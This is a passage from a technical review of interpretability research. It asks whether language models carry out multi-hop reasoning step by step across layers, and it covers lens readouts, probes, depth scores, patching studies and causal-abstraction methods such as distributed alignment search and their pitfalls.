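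- It treats the scaling factor in each normalization step as a constant.
- It treats the non-linear function in each MLP as multiplication by a fixed number.
- Where the network multiplies two signals, it divides the credit equally between them.

These changes affect only the readout, not the model's computation. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gives "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, whereas the J-lens first gives it in layer 14. At "Jordan" in a question about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. In a few cases, the J-lens misses the concept. At the token "Verona", "Italy" tops the R-lens list around layer 5 but never reaches the top thousand words on the J-lens list.

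The clearer readings probably reflect something the models use. In a test on 30 two-hop questions, deleting the R-lens direction for the bridge entity lowered accuracy more than deleting the J-lens direction did in nearly every model. The smallest models showed no improvement in readability, but the advantage generally grew with model size.

A difference of 12 layers between two versions of one tool is much larger than the 1.37 layers separating the answer from the first bridge entity in Llama 3. Patchscopes works differently from either lens and is better at reading early layers, so its error may be smaller. But an inversion this small could easily disappear with a more sensitive tool. The R-lens can also show a result too early. Like the J-lens, it gives words that a state tends to lead to, so "Japan" may appear at layer 2, before the model has retrieved the country, partly because later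 layers usually connect sushi with Japan.

Two studies of two-hop questions support the expected order without relying on layer numbers from Patchscopes. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the logit lens gave the bridge entity a high probability by layer 5 at the position of the first relation. After that layer, the answer became more likely at the position of the second relation. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looked for attention heads that carry the bridge entity to the position where the model produces the answer. To test whether each candidate head mattered, the researchers replaced its output with its average over 450 other prompts. They then used Patchscopes on some of the heads' layers. For a question in Korean, the readout was the correct bridge entity in English, "Australia". This shows that the layer's state contains Australia, but not that the head carries it. Neither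 study tests the longer chains on which Liu and colleagues found the strongest inversion.

The part of a network that researchers read can also change the apparent order. Mamba models have no attention, but alongside the residual stream they keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory updated at every token. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), intermediate results in multi-hop questions and arithmetic were most readable at an earlier depth in the recurrent state than in the residual stream. For typo correction, the order was often reversed. When Mamba-2 read a question about the US state where the Space Needle stands, both readouts gave "Seattle" at the end of "Needle". At one layer, the recurrent state kept Seattle in first place until the end of the prompt, while the residual stream lost it in between. Reading only the residual stream at those later tokens would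 suggest that the model no longer had the city.

### Probing for the graph of a proof

Zhong and colleagues represented reasoning problems as DAGs and tested whether hidden states contain information about the whole dependency graph. Their main experiments used logic puzzles from the ProofWriter dataset and the model Qwen3-14B. For each statement in a proof, they gave the model the puzzle followed by that statement alone, and averaged the hidden states over the statement's tokens. Linear probes then predicted three things from these averages: each statement's depth (how far along the proof it comes), the distance between pairs of statements, and whether one statement directly supports the other.

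All three properties were easiest to recover around layer 25, in the middle of the network. The probes did much worse when the model saw the statement without the puzzle, or when they were given word counts instead of hidden states. With shuffled labels, they recovered almost nothing. The probes were therefore detecting more than the statements' vocabulary.

The relation between proof depth and layer depth is closer to what the step-by-step view predicts. The probes best estimated the depth of early statements in lower layers and of later statements in higher layers. Direct connections between statements at similar depths also became recoverable in lower layers than connections spanning more of the proof.

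But the experiment doesn't show the model deriving one statement after another, because the researchers supplied the text of each statement and ran a separate forward pass for each. The probes measure how well the model can place a given conclusion within a proof, which may take more layers when the conclusion depends on more premises. This differs from finding an unstated conclusion at one layer and a further conclusion based on it at the next. The pattern might also come partly from the probes. If their predictions covered a wider range in higher layers, errors would shift from late statements to early ones without any change in the order of reasoning.

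Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the graph information affects the model's answers. While Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, they slightly changed its hidden states to move the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. On puzzles the model had originally got wrong, one change after 384 tokens raised the number of correct continuations from 47 to 63 out of 363. Two more changes later in the text raised it to 73. Accuracy hardly changed on puzzles the model had originally got right. Changing the hidden states can therefore improve reasoning, but the researchers used the correct proof to calculate each change, so the improvement may have come from information about the answer. The result also doesn't show that the model normally builds the graph in any particular order.

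### When the same architecture is trained on different tasks

The task a network learned may determine whether a value becomes readable early or late, even when the architecture is the same. In *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer networks of five types on three tasks: reporting whether they had read an odd or even number of 1s, tracking the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements, and counting how many brackets were still open. The table shows how accurately a linear probe could read the correct value after each layer, averaged over four training runs and rescaled so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

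| Task | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Transformer | 11% | 39% | 66% | 100% |
| Odd or even | Mamba | 11% | 21% | 45% | 100% |
| Three objects | Transformer | 18% | 29% | 46% | 91% |
| Three objects | Mamba | 17% | 30% | 56% | 100% |
| Open brackets | Transformer | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open brackets | Mamba | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

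Jiang originally described a reversal between tasks. On the odd-or-even task, the transformer built up the value gradually while Mamba produced it mostly in the last layer, but on brackets the transformer had the value at once and Mamba took longer. The averages support only part of this. The two networks look much alike on the three-object task, and individual transformers ranged from 27% to 95% at the third layer on the odd-or-even task. The tasks differ much more clearly than the networks, since both networks make the number of open brackets readable almost immediately but need all four layers for the other two tasks.

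The original explanation was that the first two tasks need only a running value, while brackets require a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. In a later version of the paper, Jiang tested this explanation by predicting the results for three new tasks before training models on them. None of the predictions held for both architectures, and Jiang dropped the explanation. The number of open brackets is also a running value, the opening brackets minus the closing ones, so tracking it doesn't require a stack. The task clearly affects where a value becomes readable, but it isn't known which property of the task is responsible.

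Another experiment in the later version changed only the task, training some networks to report the type of the innermost open bracket and others to count the open brackets in the same input. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type. At the third layer, the probe was 96% accurate on transformers trained to report the type and 54% accurate, close to the 50% expected by chance, on those trained to count. The difference did not appear in models with 1.4 billion parameters, so it may be limited to small networks trained on one task. In those networks, at least, an intermediate value becomes readable when training rewards the network for distinguishing it, which need not be when a person solving the problem would first work it out.

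The layer where a value is most readable may also come after the layers that matter most for the answer. Jiang further trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to count open brackets. The probe was most accurate at the last of the model's 12 layers, but deleting the direction it found did the most damage four layers earlier, although the size of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* similarly reports that several properties of a bracket sequence can be decoded from transformers but differ in their effects on the output.

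## Do longer problems use more layers?

If each step takes its own layers, as the step-by-step view holds, a four-step problem should need useful work at higher layers than a two-step problem. Researchers can test this without decoding any intermediate result. Csordás, Manning and Potts did so in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Among 132 open models, they found that deeper ones did better on standard tests, even after controlling for width. They wanted to know whether deeper models use their extra layers to take more steps or to spread the same computation over more layers.

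### A change halfway up the network

Csordás and colleagues first measured how much each layer changes the residual stream $h_l$, compared with what is already there:

$$\text{relative contribution} = \frac{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

On ten word problems from GSM8K, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the contributions changed at about the same point. Most layers in the first half wrote vectors that pointed partly against the stream, which removes information from it. Layers in the second half mostly strengthened what was already there.

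A small contribution can still matter, so the researchers also skipped layers one at a time. Let $\bar h$ be the residual stream in a run without layer $s$. The effect on a later layer $l$ is

$$E(s,l) = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

The value is 0 if layer $l$ adds exactly what it would have added anyway, and 1 if its contribution changes by as much as its own length. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, since a deep computation might happen only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed later contributions much less, but altered the model's predictions about as much. The upper layers therefore contribute to the predictions mostly without relying on each other.

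An intermediate result is often useful at a later token than the one where the model computed it. To test for such results, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effects only at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Logit lens readouts also began to approach the final prediction around the middle of the network. The researchers conclude that the upper half refines the prediction for the current token and produces little that the model reuses. Part of this contrast between the halves comes from the measurement, as in the later study of protein models.

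Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed the same division, and so did the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3, though less clearly. Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the pattern of the lower half composing and the upper half refining. Up to about layer 40, its layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens, and then a single layer gathered most of those results at once.

### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues tested how many layers into the network each token of a single problem is still needed. Their method, residual erasure, replaces the state at one token and one layer with an average state for that layer, which removes anything specific to the problem, and checks whether the prediction changes. If a network works out 4 + 7 − 2 + 5 from left to right, one operation per group of layers, it should still need the state at the 5 in layers where it has finished with the 4. In Llama 3.1 8B,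 however, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem remained important until about the middle of the network, and none mattered much after that. The result for a two-hop question was harder to interpret, but the second half of the network again had little effect. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but didn't use extra depth for later steps.

Sums are a weak test of this, because a network does not have to add from left to right. If it combines several numbers at once, they should all stop mattering at about the same depth.

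To compare many problems, the researchers reduced the effects of skipping layers to a single number, the depth score. They gave each layer an importance $e_l$, based on its average effect on later layers at later tokens, and took the weighted mean of the layer numbers:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

A network with four layers whose importances are 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a score of (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1) / 10 = 2. If a harder problem reversed the importances to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score would rise to 3.

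Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, which grades them by difficulty, and for MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops. The score stayed roughly flat as difficulty or the number of hops increased, and the same was true in Llama 3.1 8B and the three Qwen 3 models. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level or number of hops. A large shift towards higher layers would probably have been visible in a sample this size, but a shift of one or two layers could easily have gone undetected.

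### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

The researchers also compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. If the larger model used its extra layers for new steps, its states there should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

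The layer halfway up the small model best predicted the layer halfway up the large model, and the same match held at other relative depths. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model stretches the same computation over more layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found similar evidence in Pythia models, where each middle layer made a smaller change when the model had more layers. They also reasoned that if upper layers handled only complex material, the states of simple tokens should stop changing early. Very few tokens' states stopped early, and those they checked belonged to the first tokens of documents.

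Neither comparison rules out that a model computes additional steps in a small part of its state. Claude's multi-step answers depended on one such part, the J-space. A linear map could miss a new intermediate variable there and still predict the rest of the state well. Csordás and colleagues also note that they compared only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 days of processor time.

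### Models trained from scratch on arithmetic

The same paper provides some of the best evidence that transformers can use more layers for later steps. Csordás and colleagues trained standard transformers and MoEUT models, each with 244 million parameters, on arithmetic problems. MoEUT reuses the same layers at different depths, so an operation learned once is available again deeper in the network. They trained one version of each model to predict the whole text and another to predict only the answers.

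In residual erasure tests, all four models used greater depth for later steps of a calculation, and the effect was clearest in MoEUT. The standard transformer used much more of its upper half when it did not have to predict the questions, while MoEUT used its upper layers either way. The researchers suggest that predicting questions takes up capacity because the next number in a question could be almost anything, whereas the answer follows from what came before.

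Using more depth did not always improve results. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63% and the standard transformer 48% when both were trained to predict only the answers. When both were trained to predict the questions as well, MoEUT scored 36% and the standard transformer 41%, even though MoEUT used more of its depth.

The researchers also finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic for 10,000 steps. Its upper layers seemed to become much more important, but in individual examples the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. These experiments relied on inspecting a few examples by eye, but they suggest that the flat score reflects how large language models have learned to compute, since a standard transformer can produce a score that isn't flat.

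### Effective depth across sizes and tasks

Effective depth is the number of a network's layers that build on each other's results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) estimates it for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using simple signs of where refinement begins. One is the layer where contributions switch from opposing the residual stream to strengthening it. Another is the layer where the difference between the logit lens readout and the final prediction falls below half its maximum.

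They used three tests of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday passage continues; GSM8K, a set of math word problems; and AIME24, a mathematics competition for school students. They also compared each model with a version that the company DeepSeek had further trained to write long chains of reasoning.

| Model (number of layers) | Sign of refinement | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
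|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B (48) | Switch to strengthening | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | Half the maximum difference | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| DeepSeek version of 14B (48) | Switch to strengthening | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| | Half the maximum difference | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (64) | Switch to strengthening | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | Half the maximum difference | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| DeepSeek version of 32B (64) | Switch to strengthening | 42 | 42 | 46 |
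| | Half the maximum difference | 58 | 55 | 57 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth hardly depends on the task. In three of the four models, the switch comes three or four layers later for GSM8K than for HellaSwag, but no later for the much harder AIME24 problems than for GSM8K. Larger models had more effective layers, but their share of the total stayed roughly constant. Training on long reasoning did not increase the number of effective layers, so they attribute the gains from such training to longer written reasoning rather than deeper computation for each token.

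The measures are crude, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For the smallest DeepSeek model, the readout's difference from the final prediction halved at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME24 and layer 1 on GSM8K. The measures also mark where one kind of activity replaces another, and that point could stay the same whether the network takes two steps or five in the layers below it.

The design of the residual stream may help explain why so few upper layers depend on each other. *DepthBench* applied the same measure, $E(s,l)$, to small 32-layer models of ten different designs. Outside the lowest quarter of the network, about 1% of layer pairs in a standard transformer scored above 0.45, compared with 16% in a design where each layer uses its own mixture of all earlier layers' outputs and 7% in one with several parallel residual streams. Those two designs also improved steadily when made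 deeper and narrower at a fixed size, while the standard design got worse. The upper layers in the two alternatives depend much more on lower ones, but this does not show that these models take more reasoning steps.

### Family stories with two to ten hops

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests had defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. They generated short stories that describe a chain of family relations and stop just before the word for how two of the people are related. For example, if Anna has a son, Ben, and Ben has a sister, Clara, then Clara is Anna's daughter. The stories had two to ten hops and no distracting details. The model had to answer with a single token, so it had to work out the relation in one forward pass.

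In most of the smaller pretrained models, logit lens accuracy began to rise at the same layer for stories of every length. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it began to rise several layers later for long stories than for short ones. The step-by-step view predicts this delay, though the models often got the long stories wrong.

The researchers also used patching to find when information about each relation moved. They took a story about brothers, changed one relation to "father", and kept the cases where this changed the model's answer. They then restored the original state at one token and one layer. If restoring the changed word's state brings back the original answer, the information has not yet spread elsewhere, and if restoring the last token's state does so, it has already arrived there.

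In longer stories, information left the changed word at lower layers. On average, it also reached the last token at lower layers, but this effect disappeared when the stories contained a wider range of relations. The pretrained models thus seem to handle longer chains partly by starting earlier. A depth score might not detect this, or could even fall, because the additional work is in lower layers.

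Curth and colleagues then finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. Full finetuning adjusts every weight. A lighter method, LoRA, adds small trainable matrices, here only to the attention weights. Both kinds of model learned the task, but they differed in other ways:

| | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens accuracy on longer stories | Rises at similar layers | Rises at later layers, especially in larger models |
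| Movement of information in longer stories | Starts earlier and finishes later | The same, over many more layers |
| Stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy falls |
| Ordinary language ability | Mostly kept | Lost |

Curth and colleagues suggest that a model must use some layers for ordinary language, such as the early ones that assemble words from tokens, which limits how many it can use for reasoning. Full finetuning removed this limit. They say the limit may also explain the failures on longer stories, since a model that already uses its whole depth for ten hops has no more layers to use for fifteen.

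They also repeated part of Hu and colleagues' analysis on these stories. In pretrained models, the size and direction of each layer's contribution varied only slightly and inconsistently with the number of hops. The same measures showed clear differences in the finetuned models. These measures can therefore detect a large change in how a model uses its depth, but may miss the smaller changes that readouts and patching found in pretrained models.

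### What a flat average can hide

A depth score summarises the whole network, but a reasoning step may involve only a few of its parts. Suppose an 80-layer model has a score of 25 on easy questions, and harder ones require an additional step at layer 60 that accounts for 2% of the total importance. The score would rise only to 25.7. The score also averages a layer's effect over all later layers, so a result that only one of them uses has little effect on it. When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's output from the input of each later layer in turn, they found isolated pairs of layers with strong direct dependence, some of them far apart.

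Depth also varies between tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that when an answer from MQuAKE takes several tokens, the model's prediction of the first token settles in a much later layer than its predictions of the rest. Once the model has written "New", for example, "York" takes little further work to predict. Averaging over the answer mixes the token that required the lookups with tokens that needed hardly any. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) therefore measures the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in late layers. The depth score has a related weakness. It measures effects on later tokens, so it may barely register a lookup that finishes at the last token of the question and immediately produces the answer.

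On the hardest problems, the model may not be carrying out the steps within a forward pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH without written reasoning. Accuracy fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more. With written reasoning, accuracy stayed between 82% and 88%, and the model wrote more on longer problems. Harder problems can thus lead to more tokens or more errors instead of the use of more layers. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) also found low limits on how many steps models could plan in path-finding problems without writing anything down. Finetuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned strategies of up to five steps, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when given examples in its prompt.

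A model that takes every step internally may still need few additional layers if it joins links in parallel. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) describes a transformer that can decide whether two points in a network are connected, and that needs only two more layers when the number of points doubles. Going from two hops to four would then add one round of joining, which could easily go undetected in an average over 20 examples. This explanation fits chains of family relations better than chains of stored facts, because "father" and "brother" combine into "uncle" without anyone's name. To combine "founder" with "birthplace" in the same way, a model would need to store something about every possible founder.

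Longer problems use higher layers when a network has learned to look up facts one by one. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts about 500 people, such as who taught whom. With enough training, the models perfectly answered new four-hop questions, which require chaining four facts. The researchers then replaced some of a model's internal states with states from questions that differed in one person along the chain. At the last token, swaps for the first person had the strongest effect in layer 1, swaps for the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and swaps for later people in still higher layers.

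This is strong evidence for the hop-aligned hypothesis in that network, but the network required unusual training. It needed ten times as many training examples for three-hop questions as for two-hop questions, and a hundred times as many for four-hop questions, because the number of possible combinations of relations grows quickly with each hop. Ordinary text may contain too few long chains to teach a language model the same method.

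Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers $L$ must grow in proportion to the number of hops $k$:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits in each stored number, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $H$ the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that where the model attends does not depend on the person the question starts from. For the smallest GPT-2 (width 768, 12 heads) with 16-bit numbers, the bound requires a second layer only after more than a million hops. It therefore can't explain why the model spread four hops over several layers. The model must have done so because that solution was easiest to learn during training.

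Depth matters more directly for problems with no known shortcut. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers with one to eight layers to track rearrangements of five objects, and those with more layers could handle longer sequences.

Defenders of the refinement view can accept the weak upper half and the flat scores. The results from models trained on arithmetic, invented facts or family stories are harder for them to explain, unless they limit their claim to models trained on general text. Even in those general models, Curth and colleagues found some variation with the number of hops.

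The step-by-step view allows reasoning to use only part of the network. In Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's answer was on average decodable before the midpoint, so both lookups could finish in the first half. Short chains would then leave the second half free for refinement. The view would be harder to defend if a model used the same number of layers for ten hops as for two, provided that it answered correctly without writing anything down and that the measurements were taken at the tokens where it did the reasoning.

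On the different-route view, a longer problem may need only slightly more depth, or may use layers in an unexpected order. Curth and colleagues found some evidence of an unexpected order. In their fully finetuned models, information about the last relation in a story tended to reach the final token first, and information about the first relation tended to arrive last. A person reading the story would normally combine the relations from the beginning. But the models also passed information about early relations through later family words, so some of it may have arrived last because the models had already combined it with other relations at those words.

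## Can causal tests show which steps a network takes?

Depth scores and similar measures show how much of a network a problem uses, but not what the layers do. To test whether a network takes particular steps, researchers can write those steps as an algorithm, change an intermediate variable in it, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the answers. If the answers match for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

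### Swapping one variable

The definition in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, uses a map $\tau$ that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the algorithm, $x$ an input and $i$ an intervention that fixes some of the network's internal values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every $x$ and $i$,

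$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we first translate the input and the change, then run the algorithm. The two results must match.

Nobody can try every intervention, so researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but set a variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. In the network, this is activation patching. The difference is that the algorithm now predicts an exact answer for each swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the prediction is right:

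$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{X\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of base and source pairs, $X\leftarrow s$ means variable $X$ takes its value from the source, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

The standard example is hierarchical equality, which psychologists have used to test whether children and animals can compare relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does: $(a = b) = (c = d)$. The obvious algorithm checks each pair, in either order, and then compares the results.

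Suppose the base is circle, square, star, star. The first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is false. The source is moon, moon, cross, heart, for which the answer is also false. Now take the value of $a = b$ from the source, where it is true, and leave everything else alone. The algorithm compares true with true and answers true, which is not the answer to either input. Other guesses about what the swapped part of the network holds lead to a different prediction:

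| What the swapped part holds | Value from the source | Predicted answer on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Whether $a = b$ | true | true |
| The object $a$ | moon | false, since moon and square differ but the stars match |
| The final answer | false | false |

### Finding the variable

In a network built by hand, a variable can have its own neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes such a network for this task. One neuron outputs $a - b$ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for $b - a$. The two neurons have equal values only when $a = b$, so together they represent the first equality. Trained networks rarely work this way, because each neuron usually helps represent several variables.

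Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs true if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the base input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. For the source input (1, 1), they hold 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the base's p with the source's should make both inputs true, so the network should output true. But replacing only the first neuron's value gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs false. If the hidden values are first rotated back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is p itself. Replacing that coordinate and rotating forward again gives the hidden values for (1, 1), and the network outputs true.

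Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation by gradient descent. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer and a number of directions. They keep the network's weights fixed and train only the rotation, so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. If the rows of $R$ are the chosen directions, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the hidden states on the base and source, the swap is

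$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + R^{\mathsf T}(R h_s - R h_b)$$

This replaces the base's values along those directions with the source's and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on small three-layer networks that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. The table gives IIA for a network with 32 neurons per layer. Chance is about 50%.

| Variables swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
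|---|---|---|---|
| $a = b$ and $c = d$ | 99% | 67% | 53% |
| $a = b$ only | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| The object $a$ | 49% | 55% | 52% |

When the researchers swapped groups of individual neurons instead of rotated directions, the best score for the two equalities was 73%. They also failed to extract the identity of $a$ from the part of the state that held $a = b$, so the network seems to have computed the relation by layer 1 rather than just stored the objects. By layer 2, swapping the equalities separately no longer works well, presumably because the network has begun to combine them. The network follows the order the problem requires, checking the two independent equalities in the same layer before combining them.

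### When a perfect score comes too early

In one case from the same paper, a perfect score was misleading. The researchers took a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Their algorithm had a variable for whether the first word implies the second. At layer 9 of 12, swapping part of the hidden state matched the algorithm's predictions every time. But the researchers could then split this part into two, one for each word, and swapping the part for a single word still scored up to 98%. The state contained both "taxi" and "car", but not yet the conclusion that one implies the other. Swapping all the inputs to a step has the same effect as swapping its result, so a network can pass the test before it has taken the step.

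In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) met this problem when they tried to follow an addition through the layers. They trained the 12-layer GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, they used DAS to look for each individual number, the sum of each pair, and the complete sum. Suppose the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 6 + 1 + 3.

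| Value taken from the source | Predicted answer | Where the prediction held |
|---|---|---|
| First number, 6 | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 | Layers 1 to 4 |
| Sum of the first two, 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 | Partly, from layer 5 to layer 11 |
| Complete sum, 10 | 10 | Every layer |

The complete sum, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, fits everywhere because the network only has to give the source's answer after the swap. Swapping any part of the state that carries all the network's information about the three numbers will produce that answer, whether the part contains 10 or still contains 6, 1 and 3. The swap would succeed before, during and after the addition, so it cannot show when the addition happened.

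Partial sums have a milder form of the same weakness. A part that held 6 and 1 separately, but nothing about the third number, would also lead to 11. A swap that works at earlier layers but fails at later ones is more informative. As long as the first number can be swapped by itself, later layers still need it separately. Once that swap fails and a sum can be swapped instead, the network has probably done the addition. Feucht and colleagues located Llama's addition at a single MLP by finding such a change. In GPT-2, the change was gradual, and the complete sum did not become the only variable DAS could isolate until layer 11.

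Of the three partial sums, the sum of the first two numbers fitted best. Addition doesn't require adding those two first, and Pîslar and colleagues attribute this order to the causal mask, which prevents the model from using the third number when it processes the second. The order of the steps here seems to come from the order of the text.

The gradual change also makes intermediate scores hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps work, the algorithm may be mostly right, or it may describe some inputs and not others. Pîslar and colleagues favour the second reading, so they assign different inputs to different algorithms. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm fitted more than half of the inputs without error, while the best combination fitted 88%. They matched inputs to algorithms by checking which swaps had worked, so these combinations describe the network's behaviour but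 don't predict it. Still, if they are right that a network handles inputs differently, it may have taken a step by layer 7 for one sum but not for another, and no single layer number would describe both.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

DAS keeps any direction that produces the right answers, even if the network does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. They combined two directions at right angles to each other. The disconnected direction differs between the base and the source, but no later part of the network reads it. The dormant direction can change the output, but has the same value on both inputs:

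$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between source and base along the disconnected direction. Swapping along $v$ then gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

Only the second of the added vectors affects later layers. The output changes as if the network had stored the variable there, but the effect comes through a pathway that was inactive on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

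Such an illusion could place a step in the wrong layer. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 completes it with "Mary". According to earlier research, one of GPT-2's MLP layers contributes almost nothing to this task, but Makelov and colleagues found a direction in that layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. They argue that a direction like this probably exists in every MLP layer between the part of a network that writes a variable and the part that reads it. They consider swaps in the residual stream safer, and found a direction there whose role they could confirm by other means.

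Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects correct findings. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect through the next weights, then checks whether the swap still works. Wu and colleagues applied it to a toy network from Makelov et al.'s paper, which copies a number to its first and third neurons and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. The second neuron is always zero, so the third carries the number to the output. If the input is 1 and the third neuron's value is swapped for 5, the network outputs 5. After the removal, the same swap gives only 1.8, so the test would classify the third neuron as an illusion.

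Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps in the MLP layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model itself gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a swap shifted the model's preference between the two names. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything, and report that their own studies routinely score much higher, such as about 85% for the language model Alpaca.

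Their reply is a good reason to demand a high IIA before believing in a variable. They also treat pathways like Makelov's as genuine facts about a network. That may be fair when studying everything a network could do, but a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs plays no part in how the network usually reaches its answers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes a related distinction between swaps that create unusual states harmlessly and swaps that switch on hidden behaviour.

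### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS normally allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under a few further conditions they consider reasonable for current networks. The set of inputs must be countable, as the set of all possible texts is. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every output. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in a compatible order.

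A complicated enough map, like a powerful probe, can do the reasoning itself. If no layer loses information about the input, the map can recover the input from the hidden state, compute the intermediate variable and produce a new state that leads to the required answer.

The researchers tested this on hierarchical equality again, replacing the rotations with non-linear maps built from small reversible neural networks. Scores with rotations fell sharply by the third layer, much as in the original study, but scores with the non-linear maps were nearly perfect at every layer, so the pattern that had suggested an order disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

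They found the same on the task with two names. The non-linear maps matched an algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training. With linear maps, the match improved roughly in line with the model's performance.

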